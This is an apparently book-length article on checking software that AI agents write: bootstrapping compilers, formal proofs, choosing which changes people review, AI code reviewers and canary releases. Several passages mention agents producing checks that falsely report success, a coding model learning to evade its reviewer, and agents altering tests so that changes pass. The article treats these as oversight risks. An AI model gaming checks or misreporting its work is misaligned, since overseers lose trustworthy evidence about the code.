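At first Claude had reference programs. It built the system with gcc, a standard C compiler that people had written, and compared its own linker's output with that of an existing tool, byte for byte. Those references disappeared once the new tools took over the build, so Claude needed another check. Compilers offer an unusual one, because a compiler can compile its own source code:

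1. gcc compiles the new tools' source code. The result is Stage 1.
2. Stage 1 compiles the same source code into Stage 2.
3. Stage 2 compiles it again into Stage 3.
4. The check passes if Stage 2 and Stage 3 are identical, byte for byte.

Stage 1 and Stage 2 will normally differ, because gcc and the new compiler choose different instructions. But if both behave as the source code requires, they should produce the same output from the same input, so Stage 2 and Stage 3 should match. Monperrus calls this check a fixed-point oracle, and it requires no reference program or expected answer.

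TinyMonOS reached its fixed point, but a compiler can reach one and still mishandle anything its own source code doesn't use. For example, Claude's assembler got one kind of 64-bit value wrong. None of the small test programs used such a value, but the startup code did, and only a test that booted the whole system exposed the fault.

Claude ran its four scripted checks 125 times, and they failed 23 times. From the full record of the session, Monperrus counted 113 defects in the system, 45 of which produced no error message. One of these made the compiler use the wrong formula for positions in a list. Programs wrote and read their lists with the same wrong formula, so the mistakes cancelled out, a small case of common-mode failure. The defect showed up only when a program had to read a list that Linux had written.

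Another 12 defects were in the checks. For example, a test without an expected result never ran. Some of Claude's improvised commands printed "IDENTICAL" even though an earlier step had failed, which misled Claude about the cause. A comparison script should report success only if every earlier step succeeded, and a team should run it on two files that differ to check that it reports the difference. Monperrus used agents to search the record for defects, and they may have missed some. The project was also just one session with one model, so the counts don't show how often such defects occur elsewhere.

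### A compiler that hides its own fault

The fixed-point check also misses an attack that Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Suppose someone changes a compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the login program. Anyone who reads the compiler's source code can see the change. So the attacker adds a second change, which makes the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiles a compiler, then builds it once and restores the clean source code. From then on, compiling the clean source with the compromised compiler produces another compromised compiler.

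Stage 2 and Stage 3 of such a compiler would be identical, with the trap in both. The check shows that a compiler reproduces itself, but not that the first copy was free of the trap. This is unlikely to be a problem for TinyMonOS, since gcc would have needed a trap that recognised a compiler nobody had yet written. A team that worries about it can repeat the build from a second, unrelated compiler and see whether Stage 2 is the same.

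### Proving something about the refund function

Unlike a test, which checks only particular inputs, a proof covers every input its statement allows. The earlier function `refund(paid, fee, days)` is short enough to use as an example.

Suppose the shop wants to be sure that a refund is never negative and never exceeds the price. The property is that, for any whole numbers with `paid` and `fee` at least zero:

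0 ≤ refund(paid, fee, days) ≤ paid

The function can finish in three ways, so the proof has three cases:

1. If `days` is more than 30, the result is 0, which is between 0 and `paid`.
2. If `days` is at most 30 and `fee` is greater than `paid`, the result is again 0.
3. Otherwise `fee` is at most `paid`, so `paid - fee` is at least 0. Because `fee` is at least 0, `paid - fee` is also at most `paid`.

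This is a general proof, since it holds for a £10 book and a £10 million yacht. A bounded proof covers inputs only up to a limit. With whole-pound prices and fees from £0 to £100 and returns from day 0 to day 60, there are 101 × 101 × 61 = 622,261 combinations, and a computer can try them all. If a later agent adds a bonus to refunds on purchases over £500, that check will still pass, because it tries no price above £100. Datadog's team used bounded proofs of broadly this kind, with a cleverer tool than trying every combination.

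A function whose whole body is `return 0` satisfies the property too, and its proof is even shorter. The shop can rule it out with a second property requiring that a return within 30 days pays exactly `paid - fee` when the fee is no more than the price. But if the policy allows only 28 days, the proof is still valid even though the code wrongly pays refunds on days 29 and 30. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification, and that choosing what to prove becomes the hard part as agents make proofs easier to produce.

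### The checker and everything around it

Proofs about real software are far too long to check by hand. An agent writes the proof in a formal language such as Rocq or Lean, and a small program called a kernel checks that each step follows from the earlier ones, so nobody has to trust the agent or read its proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers writing these proofs an ideal job for language models, because the kernel will reject any nonsense they invent.

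The team does have to trust the checker, and differential testing helps here too. Lean (2026) points out that disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would reveal alone. *Keel* (2026) describes a test that ran two proof checkers for use inside an operating system on about 64 million deliberately damaged proofs. The Keel checker, which has its own correctness proof, never crashed or hung. Some inputs triggered warnings in the other checker, and under certain settings those warnings can halt the whole machine.

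A proof also doesn't cover the software surrounding the proved code. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes fuzzing a compression library that had a correctness proof in Lean. In 105 million runs, the library's own code had no memory errors. The fuzzing found two bugs, both outside the part that the proofs covered. One was a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs.

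### Proofs for 123 libraries

Until recently, proofs took too much work to be practical for most software. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the 2009 proof of seL4, an operating-system kernel, at about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem.

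Somebody would normally have to write a specification for each library. Anthropic and Theorem avoided this by using existing test programs from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software. Each test program takes an arbitrary input and passes it to the library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports 239 of them. For each one, Claude had to prove that the program ends normally, without a memory error or a failed assertion, on every input smaller than 64 megabytes. The proofs don't cover larger inputs, but no computer could try every input below the limit, so Claude had to reason about them instead.

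The work uncovered bugs that fuzzing had missed for years. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude found and fixed hundreds of them, including a buffer overflow in the widely used library libexpat. A proof attempt can expose even a rarely triggered bug because the proof fails at any case where the claim is false.

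*Pre-QED* (2026), a paper on specifying the environment in which a program runs, describes the limits of these proofs. Each proof covers only the calls that its test program makes, so it guarantees nothing about an application that uses the same library differently. The proofs assume that the models of the processor and operating system are accurate, and they cover only programs that do one thing at a time on RISC-V processors. *Pre-QED* also expresses doubt that programs written for fuzzing are a good basis for verification. Someone still needs to read the statement that each proof establishes, though not the proof itself, which is about 600,000 lines long.

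RISC-V is much less common than x86, the design behind most PCs and servers. Leip (2026) reports a proof for a complete x86 program running on Linux in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*. Like the 123-library project, this one proves properties of the compiled program instead of its source code, so the compiler doesn't have to be trusted. This also rules out Thompson's trap for this program, because the proof would fail if the compiler had inserted something that broke the property being proved.

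The proofs' largest omission is whether the libraries give the right answers. A refund function that adds the fee instead of subtracting it returns the wrong amount without ever crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that logic bugs, which break the unwritten rules for how software should work, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. OpenNET reports one further case in which Claude proved more than the absence of crashes, showing that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression code follows the published standard for that format.

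For the same reason, comparing 123 libraries with seL4's 20 person-years makes the new work look more impressive than it is. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what a detailed specification requires, which is much harder than proving that a program doesn't crash. A closer comparison is *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), in which agents helped to prove a theorem about xv6, a small teaching operating system, in 102 days. The proof is 1.6 million lines long, for 6,657 lines of kernel code. The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the standard RISC-V model, on which the theorem relies. The RISC-V bug is some reason to be wary of calling a system "formally verified" without saying what the proof assumes.

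### When each check applies

An old program is a good reference when the new one should do the same job in a different way. A team rewriting Leila's payment service in another language can replay a month of requests through both versions, using the imitation bank so that no customer pays twice. But the old version's bugs then count as correct behaviour. If it charges Leila again after a second login, a faithful port will too, and the comparison will show no difference. The team should therefore also run its hidden scenarios on the old version, and list in advance the behaviour it wants to change.

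A new feature has no existing version to compare against, so someone who knows what it should do has to supply the expected results. Comparing the new program with the old one can still reveal unintended changes to everything else, as in Meta's tests for a single change.

A proof needs an old program only if the property being proved refers to one. Theorem's *lf-lean* combines the two methods by generating the property from the original program. The property states that the translation behaves the same way as the original on every input. Models translated 97 percent of the 1,276 statements in a programming textbook from Rocq to Lean, with proofs of this kind and no human help. Such proofs are much easier for Rocq code, which has an exact mathematical meaning, than they would have been for Bun. Requiring a proof of equivalence would also have preserved Bun's old bugs.

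For most business software, proof is worth the trouble only for a few rules that are short, stable and would do serious harm if broken. "No user's key ever has two transactions" is a good candidate, unlike "the screen reassures the customer". Before an agent starts on the proof, the team should check that deliberately bad programs, such as a payment service that refuses every payment, don't satisfy the rule.

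## Choosing which changes a person still reads

A payment service may have one or two rules worth proving, but its agents may submit hundreds of changes a week, and most of those changes have neither a proof nor an old program to compare with. Tests will catch many of the faults in them, and people can still read some of the code. A team with time to read one change in ten will get far more out of that time if it chooses those changes well.

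### Ranking changes by likely loss

Reading a change is worth more when a serious fault is likely to have got past the tests, when that fault would be expensive, and when the reader is likely to notice it. Dividing by the reading time makes changes comparable:

value per minute = P(fault) × P(reader notices) × cost of the fault / minutes to read

Size and novelty mostly affect the chance of a fault. A long change has more places where one can occur, and a project's first use of a new payment provider has few tests or examples around it. Possible harm and reversibility determine how serious a fault would be. A team can correct a wrong colour in a minute, but it can't easily get back money sent to the wrong account.

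Here are four changes to the payment service, with illustrative figures and a reader who notices half of the serious faults:

| Change | Chance of a serious fault | Cost of the fault | Minutes to read | Value per minute |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rename a button | 0.1% | £200 | 2 | £0.05 |
| Redesign the statements page | 2% | £500 | 60 | £0.08 |
| Look up payment keys in a new way | 1% | £50,000 | 10 | £25 |
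| Delete payment records after seven years | 2% | £200,000 | 15 | £133 |

The figures are guesses, but they don't have to be accurate to rank the changes. Reviewing the key lookup is worth about 300 times as much per minute as reviewing the redesign, so it would still come first if someone had overestimated its risk tenfold. A team that ranked changes by size alone would have spent its hour on the statements page.

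A script can rank changes by the files and database tables they touch. It should also assess all the changes for one task together, because otherwise a risky piece of work could be split into ten small pull requests that each look harmless. The agent that wrote a change shouldn't rank it, since an agent that has misunderstood a change may describe it as a minor clean-up.

### The changes to read every time

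For a few kinds of change, a mistake in the ranking would be too expensive, so a person should read all of them before they merge:

- changes to who may see or do what
- changes to code that moves money or calculates amounts
- changes that delete data or alter how the system stores it
- changes to the tests, the other checks and the release rules, including this list

The last item is the easiest to overlook. One altered line in the test configuration can make every later change appear to pass, whereas a fault in the refund code affects refunds. *AI builds, We Analyze* (2026) examined 387 pull requests in which agents changed build files, the instructions for turning source code into a working program. Developers merged 61.4 percent of them, mostly as soon as the automated checks had passed and without editing anything. Most of these merges may have been fine, but passing is weaker evidence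 when the change can affect what the checks do.

The list has to stay short, or people will start to skim. Suppose a team merges 1,000 changes a week and has 20 hours for reading. If the list has 40 changes, reading them at 15 minutes each takes ten hours. Reading the 30 highest-ranked of the others at ten minutes each takes another five. That leaves five hours, enough for 60 ordinary changes at five minutes each.

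### Sixty changes at random

The team should choose those 60 at random. The list and the ranking both depend on what somebody already worries about, so only a random sample can show how often serious defects turn up where nobody expected them.

Suppose the reader finds no serious defect in the 60 changes. If 5 percent of the ordinary changes had one, a random sample of 60 would all be clean only 4.6 percent of the time (0.95^60 ≈ 0.046). A rate much above 5 percent is therefore unlikely, but a rate of about 5 percent is still possible, and would mean more than 40 serious defects a week among the 870 changes that nobody read.

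This also assumes that the reader notices every serious defect. A reader who notices half of them could find nothing in 60 changes when the true rate was about 10 percent. Four weeks with no serious defects found, or 240 changes, would lower the limit for a perfect reader to about 1.2 percent, as long as the agents and the kind of work stayed the same.

The team should draw the sample after the builder has submitted its work, so the builder can't know which changes someone will read. When a reader finds a serious defect, the team should search the unread changes for the same mistake and move that kind of change up the ranking.

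### What AI reviewers find

An AI reviewer has time to read all 1,000 changes. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents CRBugBench, which measures what such a reviewer would catch using 1,800 review tasks based on bugs that people had confirmed and fixed. Of these, 1,000 come from 98 open-source projects and 800 from two very large repositories at one company. Human reviewers had caught some of the bugs before the code was merged. Others were found later, and the researchers traced each one to the pull request that introduced it.

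The reviewing agent receives the change, its description and the project as it stood at the time. Nobody tells it that there is a bug. It lists its findings with the most serious first, and it succeeds if at least two of three LLM judges agree that one of the first five matches the known bug.

The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, found 71.9 percent of the bugs in the open-source tasks. Checking each change took about ten minutes and cost $2.97. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, found 47.7 percent. Opus 5 did better on bugs that people caught before merging (79.6 percent) than on those they found only later (64.2 percent).

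Yang and colleagues also give a figure of 50 percent for people alone, which follows from their choice of tasks and doesn't measure human skill. Half of the open-source tasks use bugs that reviewers caught and half use bugs that they missed. Their figure for people and the agent together, 82.1 percent, is the average of 100 and 64.2.

The two rates are more useful separately. The agent found almost two thirds of the bugs that human reviewers had missed, which is a strong reason to add an agent to human review. It also missed a fifth of the bugs that human reviewers had caught, so a team that replaced its reviewers with the agent would let bugs like these through.

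Every task in CRBugBench contains a bug, so the results don't show how often the agent raises false alarms about sound code. Opus 5 listed about six findings per change. If it lists nearly as many for sound changes, a rule that sends every change with a finding to a person would send almost every change.

### Where AI reviewers miss bugs

On the company's code, the agents' performance fell by up to 25.5 percent. Only 22.8 percent of the company's bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1 percent in the open-source tasks, and this difference explained about a fifth of the gap. Finding the other bugs required knowledge of other files or of the project, or a test run. A team with a large private codebase should therefore expect less than 71.9 percent, and can find out how much less by building a similar test from its own past bugs.

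The agents also did worse on large changes, on changes that mixed several kinds of file, and on bug fixes. Yang and colleagues suggest that an agent reviewing a bug fix may concentrate on whether the fix works and overlook what else it breaks. These findings support using size in the ranking and asking builders for small, separate changes instead of one large mixed one.

Most failures came after the agent had opened the right file. Across six leading models, the agents opened the file with the bug in 95.6 percent of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2 percent. They spent most of their time reading and searching and seldom ran the code. In one task, from the browser-testing project Selenium, a code comment and the pull request's description both described what a condition was supposed to do, but the condition did something else, and every model approved the change. This weakness matters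 more when agents write the code, because an agent that writes a wrong program will often describe it confidently.

Yang and colleagues conclude that a "lights-off" software factory, which runs with little or no human supervision, is justified only for narrow changes with minor consequences. They want an accountable person to make the final decision on all other changes. Given how much the models improved in five months, a team should often recheck which changes need that person's decision.

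### Reviewing every change at OpenAI

OpenAI's code-review model reads every pull request in the company's internal repositories. A talk about this work, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025), reports that more than 80 percent of developers' reactions to the model's comments were positive. The model does better when it can see the whole repository rather than only the changed lines.

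Reviewers of this kind can report every possible problem or only the ones they are sure of. Trębacz proposes posting a comment only if its expected benefit exceeds the cost of checking it and the cost of being wrong. In symbols, with *p* as the chance that the comment is right:

*p* × harm avoided > cost of checking + (1 − *p*) × cost of acting on a false claim

Suppose a comment is 10 percent likely to be right and costs £30 of an engineer's time to check, and the engineer will recognise a false claim, so the last term is zero. If the comment concerns a £5,000 double charge, the reviewer should post it, because the expected benefit is £500. If it concerns a £50 layout problem, the expected benefit is only £5, so the reviewer should not post it. A team should therefore let its AI reviewer raise many more doubtful points about payment code than about page layouts.

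The 80 percent figure measures how people liked the comments they received, so it doesn't account for bugs the model missed. People's reactions can also be wrong. Trębacz describes dismissing comments on her own code, then finding after an hour of investigation that the model had been right.

She also reports that some developers had begun to rely on the review as proof that code was safe to deploy. The company tracks how often problems still get through and had not found this to be a big problem by November 2025. The models that write and review the code are both part of Codex, so they may share blind spots, and the writing model could also learn to produce code that the reviewing model doesn't flag.

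### Meta's trial of self-review

Meta has tried using AI signals to decide which changes can skip a second human reader. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, ARCTIC. It infers the developer's intention from their conversation with the coding agent, then compares this with a plain-language summary of what the code does. Its Spotlight component marks the few parts of the change that most need human attention. If the code matches the intention and Spotlight marks nothing, the developer can vouch for the change and merge it without waiting for a colleague.

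However, a lack of comments from Spotlight is weak evidence that a change has no problems. In a test on 208 changes in which human reviewers had found a real problem, Spotlight commented on 58 percent. One of its top five findings was in the right place for only 9.8 percent of the changes, compared with 3.0 percent for Meta's previous AI reviewer. A reader who looked only at the parts Spotlight marked would therefore miss most of the known problems.

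During the rollout in spring 2026, Meta attributed no defects to self-reviewed changes, but engineers reverted (undid) 0.33 percent of them, compared with 0.17 percent of standard changes. Maddila and colleagues consider this rate acceptable for an early trial. It is still a little worrying, because the self-reviewed changes had passed ARCTIC's checks and should have been safer than average. The paper doesn't give the number of self-reviewed changes, so the difference could be due to chance. Teams also chose whether to take part, so those that did may differ from other teams in ways that affect reverts.

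The same paper gives some indication of what human readers should look for. Security made up 19.1 percent of human review comments at Meta but only 2.0 percent of AI comments, while the AI reviewer wrote far more about style and design. The true gap in security comments is probably smaller, because the human sample included only comments that had led to code changes, while the AI sample also included comments that developers had ignored. Among AI comments that developers had acted on, security's share was 20.1 percent.

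### Changes that work but that a maintainer would refuse

A reviewer may reject a change that contains no bug, for instance because it duplicates code the project already has. METR (2026), which tests AI systems, found that maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the test-passing changes that agents wrote for a popular benchmark. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to feedback.

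Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) measures this with newer models. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects and the criteria for accepting a solution, spending over 40 hours on each task. Some criteria are blocking, so a solution that fails one scores zero. When the benchmark launched in October 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5 percent, down from 54.6 percent on the benchmark's previous version. Kimi K3 fell from 44.2 to 17.7 percent. These scores are weighted averages over the criteria, not the share of solutions that maintainers would merge. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has an interest in how people measure such products.

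The new version puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that a competent programmer would infer without being told. If a request describes a bug that also exists in a neighbouring part of the program, a thorough agent fixes both. In the payment service, an agent might stop the phone app from charging twice but leave the same fault in the website. A hidden scenario that tests the website would catch that, but scenarios don't detect duplicated code, such as a helper function that an agent has written four times. The people who read the random 60 should note problems like this too, even though they aren't serious defects, because they make later changes harder.

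Human approval isn't a perfect standard either. In 80 percent of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and the company's audits often found overlooked edge cases in the merged versions. One audit found a security hole, which Cognition reported to the project.

### Does skipping review lead to more repairs?

*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed the lines added to 182 open-source projects between May 2025 and May 2026. Later commits changed or deleted lines written by AI agents at about the same overall rate as lines written by people. But corrective commits, mostly bug fixes, changed or deleted agents' lines at a 49 percent higher rate. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0 percent of agents' lines and 2.7 percent of people's.

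They then looked for project features associated with a heavier maintenance burden for agents' code. The strongest was the share of all pull requests that the project merged without review. Their model estimates that the burden is 1.75 times as heavy in a project that reviews nothing as in one that reviews everything, or about 6 percent heavier for every ten percentage points merged without review (1.75^0.1 ≈ 1.06). The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio runs from 1.01 to 3.04, so the increase per ten points could be between 0.1 and 12 percent. The model's six features together explained only 6 percent of the variation between projects.

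This result supports code review less strongly than it seems to. "Burden" here means how quickly later commits change agents' lines compared with people's lines in the same project. Those commits include new features as well as repairs, so the result doesn't show that unreviewed projects have more bugs. Xia and Miller also chose the six features after exploring the data, which makes a barely significant result less convincing. In their results, projects that changed more test files had a heavier burden, though not significantly, yet they write that weak testing pointed in the same direction.

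They call the link an association. Projects that skip review may also give their experimental features to agents and leave the stable core to people, so agents' lines would change sooner even if review made no difference. Review could also have a real effect, but mostly by making corrections happen earlier, because a correction that a reviewer requests before merging doesn't count as maintenance, while the same correction a week later does.

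### Reverts and the company an agent keeps

In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) measured how often merged pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 were reverted within 90 days. The revert rate was 6.1 percent for OpenAI Codex, 11.5 percent for people and 14.5 percent for Devin. The rates for GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code did not differ significantly from the rate for people.

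Human review was recorded for 5.4 percent of Codex's pull requests and 51.2 percent of Copilot's, yet Copilot's were reverted at about twice the rate. This doesn't show that reviewing code causes reverts, because teams may use Codex for easier work or review the changes that worry them more carefully. Kraishan points out that nobody assigned agents to tasks at random. The human pull requests also came from 810 projects that used agents, while many of Codex's came from other projects.

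Kraishan's method of counting reverts adds to the uncertainty. It searches later commits to each pull request's most-changed file for messages that mention a revert, so it would also count a commit that undid someone else's change to that file. This may be one reason these rates are so much higher than Meta's.

### The same code, measured 88 ways

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, tested how much such results depend on the method. They compared how long agents' and people's code lasted before someone modified it, using 854,139 lines from 215 projects. They ran the comparison in 88 ways, varying choices such as what counts as a modification and whether each line or each pull request counts once.

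Code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than people's. The method of comparison changed the size of this difference but almost never its direction. For Devin, which works more independently, the direction depended on the method. One enormous pull request contained 41.7 percent of all Devin's lines, and hardly anyone had modified it. Devin's code seemed to last slightly longer than people's when every line counted equally, but less long when every pull request counted equally.

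Lines from the same project also tend to change together, so, like repeated runs of one scenario, they provide less evidence than the same number of independent lines. Rahman and colleagues found that Devin's code changed significantly sooner than people's in 15 of 22 comparisons across projects when they ignored this, but in only 3 when they allowed for it. They found no significant difference when they compared code within the same projects.

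They also repeated Xia and Miller's comparison of corrective changes on their own data. When they sorted commits mainly by keywords, the corrective rate for agents' code was 32 percent lower than for people's, but when they used language models to sort them, it was 37 percent higher. Neither difference was statistically significant. After adjusting for the models' labelling errors, Rahman and colleagues found that about a quarter of modifications fixed a defect, whether agents or people had written the code. The 49 percent figure may still be right for Xia and Miller's projects, but it isn't enough to support a general claim that agents' code needs more fixing.

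People also leave code alone when nobody uses or understands it, so code that lasts isn't necessarily good. In this data, people made 87.7 percent of the commits that modified agents' code. A team that stops reading changes when they arrive may still have to read them later, when something needs fixing.

### Letting chance decide who gets a review

Rahman and colleagues did not re-examine the link between skipped reviews and maintenance, so that link rests on Xia and Miller's study alone. To find out whether review causes fewer problems, a team could randomly choose which changes outside its always-read list a person reads before merging. The read and unread changes would then be alike on average in size, urgency and difficulty, so a later difference in reverts or serious defects would be due to the reading or to chance.

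A team would need about 15,000 changes in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference like the one at Meta, 0.17 percent versus 0.33 percent. At five minutes per change, reading one group would take 1,250 hours. A company of Meta's size could run that experiment, but a small team can't. A small team can still count the serious defects that readers find in the 60 randomly chosen changes each week, since those defects would otherwise have reached production in unread changes.

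## Releasing in stages and reading production signals

Most changes that agents write will reach production unread, and a few will contain serious defects that no test caught. A staged release limits the damage by giving the new version a small share of the production workload at first, and more only if its telemetry compares well with the old version's.

### From copied requests to every customer

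Suppose the payment service now handles a million requests a day. A cautious release of a new version might go like this:

1. Shadow traffic: a router sends each live request to the old version as usual, and a copy to the new one. A script compares the responses and throws the new version's away, so customers see only the old version's.
2. Canary release: the router moves 1 percent of customers, or about 10,000 requests a day, to the new version, which now answers them for real.
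3. Wider steps: the share rises to 10 percent, then 50, then 100, with a waiting period at each step.
4. Automatic rollback: throughout the release, a program compares the telemetry with preset limits. If the new version breaks one, the router sends everyone back to the old version without waiting for a person.

The shadow copy needs an imitation bank and its own database, or it will pay every invoice a second time. Running it is a safe way to find out how the new version handles real inputs and load, much as Datadog found the memory problem in redis-rust. But nobody sees the shadow version's screens, so this stage can't show whether they confuse people.

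In the canary stage, the router should assign each customer, rather than each request, to one version, so that Leila's payment and her retry normally reach the same version. The two versions share a database, so each must be able to read what the other writes. Suppose the old version stores £480 as 480 and the new one stores it as 48,000 pence. After a rollback, the old version would read the new records as payments of £48,000. To avoid this, the team can first release a version that reads both formats, and start writing pence only when no server runs the older code.

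### Signals to compare

| Signal | Measure for the payment service | A fault that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | Share of requests that fail | The bank rejects a renamed field |
| Delay | Time within which 99 percent of requests finish | A slow search for payment keys |
| Resource use | Memory and processor time per server | Memory that the program never releases |
| Business counts | Payments per order, refunds per payment | Double charges |
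| Complaints | Messages to customer service per 1,000 customers | A misleading screen |

The first three signals would miss Leila's double charge. The service reports success both times, so the error rate doesn't rise. Nothing slows down either. But payments per order rise above one. If each order should have exactly one payment, a single order with two is enough reason to stop the release.

Averages can hide a delay. If 98 of every 100 requests take a tenth of a second and the other two take five seconds, the average is a fifth of a second, while the 99th percentile in the table is five seconds. Complaints arrive late, and many unhappy customers never send one, but they are useful because they don't depend on any code the builder wrote.

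The team should compare versions running at the same time, because errors and delays change with the hour and the day of the week.

### How many requests a comparison needs

Suppose 0.1 percent of requests fail on the old version and the team wants to notice if the new version doubles that. By the usual standards, the comparison should raise a false alarm only 5 percent of the time when the versions are equally good (5 percent significance), and should detect a real doubling 80 percent of the time (80 percent power). With error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the standard approximation is:

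requests per version = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to 5 percent significance and 80 percent power. For error rates of 0.1 and 0.2 percent, the formula gives about 23,500 requests per version, in which the team would expect about 24 errors from the old version and 47 from the new one. The canary needs a little over two days to collect that many requests. A much worse fault shows up sooner. For example, distinguishing an error rate of 1 percent from 0.1 percent takes about 1,050 requests, or two and a half hours.

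Counting affected customers is safer than counting failed requests, because 40 failed requests from one customer's broken phone provide little more evidence than one, just as repeated runs of one scenario add little to the first.

A comparison that finds no significant difference doesn't show that the versions are equally good. If each had 24 errors in 23,500 requests, or about 0.1 percent, the new version's true error rate could still be about 0.06 percentage points higher, at 95 percent confidence. A team that wants to rule out a doubling of the error rate should say so in advance and check that the upper limit on the increase is below 0.1 points.

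### Fixing the criteria beforehand

People tend to check a release dashboard repeatedly, and each extra check raises the chance of a false alarm. If the team checks five times during the canary and stops the first time a difference is significant at 5 percent, that chance is about 14 percent. With ten checks it is about 19 percent. The simplest correction divides the 5 percent among the checks, so each of five checks uses a 1 percent threshold. This raises the number of requests needed per version from 23,500 to about 35,000. Other statistical methods need fewer requests than this correction because they set a very strict limit for early checks and a looser one for the last.

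Watching 20 signals has a similar effect. If they were independent and each had a 5 percent false-alarm rate, at least one would raise an alarm in 64 percent of sound releases. People would soon learn to ignore the alarms. Someone in a hurry could also wait for a quiet hour, or choose whichever signal happened to look good. The team therefore has to choose the signals, the limits and the times of the checks before the canary starts:

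```
Canary for version 412

Stop at once       One order has two payments.
                   Telemetry is missing for five minutes.
Stop if worse      The error rate is higher at 1% significance
                   at any of five checks, 7,000 requests apart.
Go wider only if   After 35,000 requests per version, the extra
                   error rate is below 0.1 percentage points
                   at 95% confidence.
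```

Lonkar (2026) proposes similar rules in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, a theoretical paper about agents that change their own prompts and tools. Lonkar would freeze each candidate before testing it, set the largest acceptable loss in advance, and reject any candidate that breaks a mandatory rule, however much it improves performance. If a developer uses a test result to change the candidate, the changed candidate needs fresh data. So if an agent repairs version 412 on the second day of a canary, the result is version 413 and the count starts again from zero. Lonkar hasn't tried the scheme on a real system, but the fresh-data rule follows from the same reasoning as the rule about worn-out hidden tests.

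### A fault in one request out of 100,000

Some faults are too rare for a canary to catch reliably. If the canary receives 1 percent of the traffic, or 10,000 requests a day, a fault that affects one request in 100,000 will appear about once in ten days. A three-day canary has a 74 percent chance of missing it (0.99999^30,000 ≈ 0.74). To have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, the team needs about 300,000 requests, which takes 30 days at 1 percent of the traffic or three days at 10 percent. After the full release, the same fault would occur about ten times a day.

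Even when the fault appears, it may not stand out, because at an ordinary error rate of 0.1 percent, ten days of canary traffic contain about 100 other errors. A single case won't show up in the general error rate, but an alarm for one specific impossibility, such as an order with two payments, can catch it. Finding such faults in a simulator before release is much better.

A long canary is also risky when the change closes a security hole, because 99 percent of customers keep running the vulnerable version. Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation'* that in autumn 2026 AI models were finding vulnerabilities faster than companies could safely patch them. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked badly implemented patches to that November's outages at American banks and to an outage in an internal National Security Agency system. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity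 Alliance told Forlini that staff don't always have time to test every update fully. For an urgent patch, a team might cut the canary to an hour. It would still have about a 50 percent chance of catching a version that fails on 1 percent of requests, which is much better than releasing that version to everyone at once.

### Microsoft's outage of November 2026

Even months in full production may not expose a fault. On 12 November 2026, most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, lost access to their mailboxes. The disruption lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, based on the times in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026). Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes it to a latent Windows defect that had been present for months on the gateway servers that connect users to Exchange. Microsoft ruled out a cyberattack and added, "This change was not caused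 by AI tooling."

The defect came with a July update written specifically for those servers, according to *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026). Under heavy load, it led to lock contention, in which tasks on one machine delay each other while waiting for a shared resource. The update had passed its load tests, but those tests focused on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, and this contention is worse on machines with more cores.

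The update then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble, far longer than any canary would last. Eventually, three conditions coincided: some gateway servers were out of service, Teams traffic had moved to the Exchange gateways, and North American use reached its daily peak. Microsoft considers this combination within normal operating limits. It attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated fault in its preliminary report, but to planned maintenance in its final one. When servers stopped responding, automatic systems moved their traffic to healthy ones, which then failed too. Within two hours, more than 80 percent of the servers were unresponsive.

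The Straits Times' *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage* (2026) describes about 15 hours of scattered server failures after the Teams traffic moved. Microsoft had little idea that these were early signs of a larger problem, and it then took another 15 hours to start deploying a fix. Rolling back recent updates had no effect because the faulty update was months old, so engineers had to write a new one to restore the earlier behaviour. Servers that came back online failed again under the waiting traffic.

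A canary that created the difficult conditions on purpose might have helped, whereas just running the canary for longer probably would not have, since more quiet days add little evidence about a busy one. A team can send several times the usual share of requests to a few servers, covering every type of hardware it uses, while part of the capacity is switched off. It can also limit how much traffic each remaining server accepts, which makes a failure less likely to spread, although some customers would get an error message. For old faults, a searchable history of the changes to each component would be more useful than a button that undoes the latest release.

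### What telemetry misses

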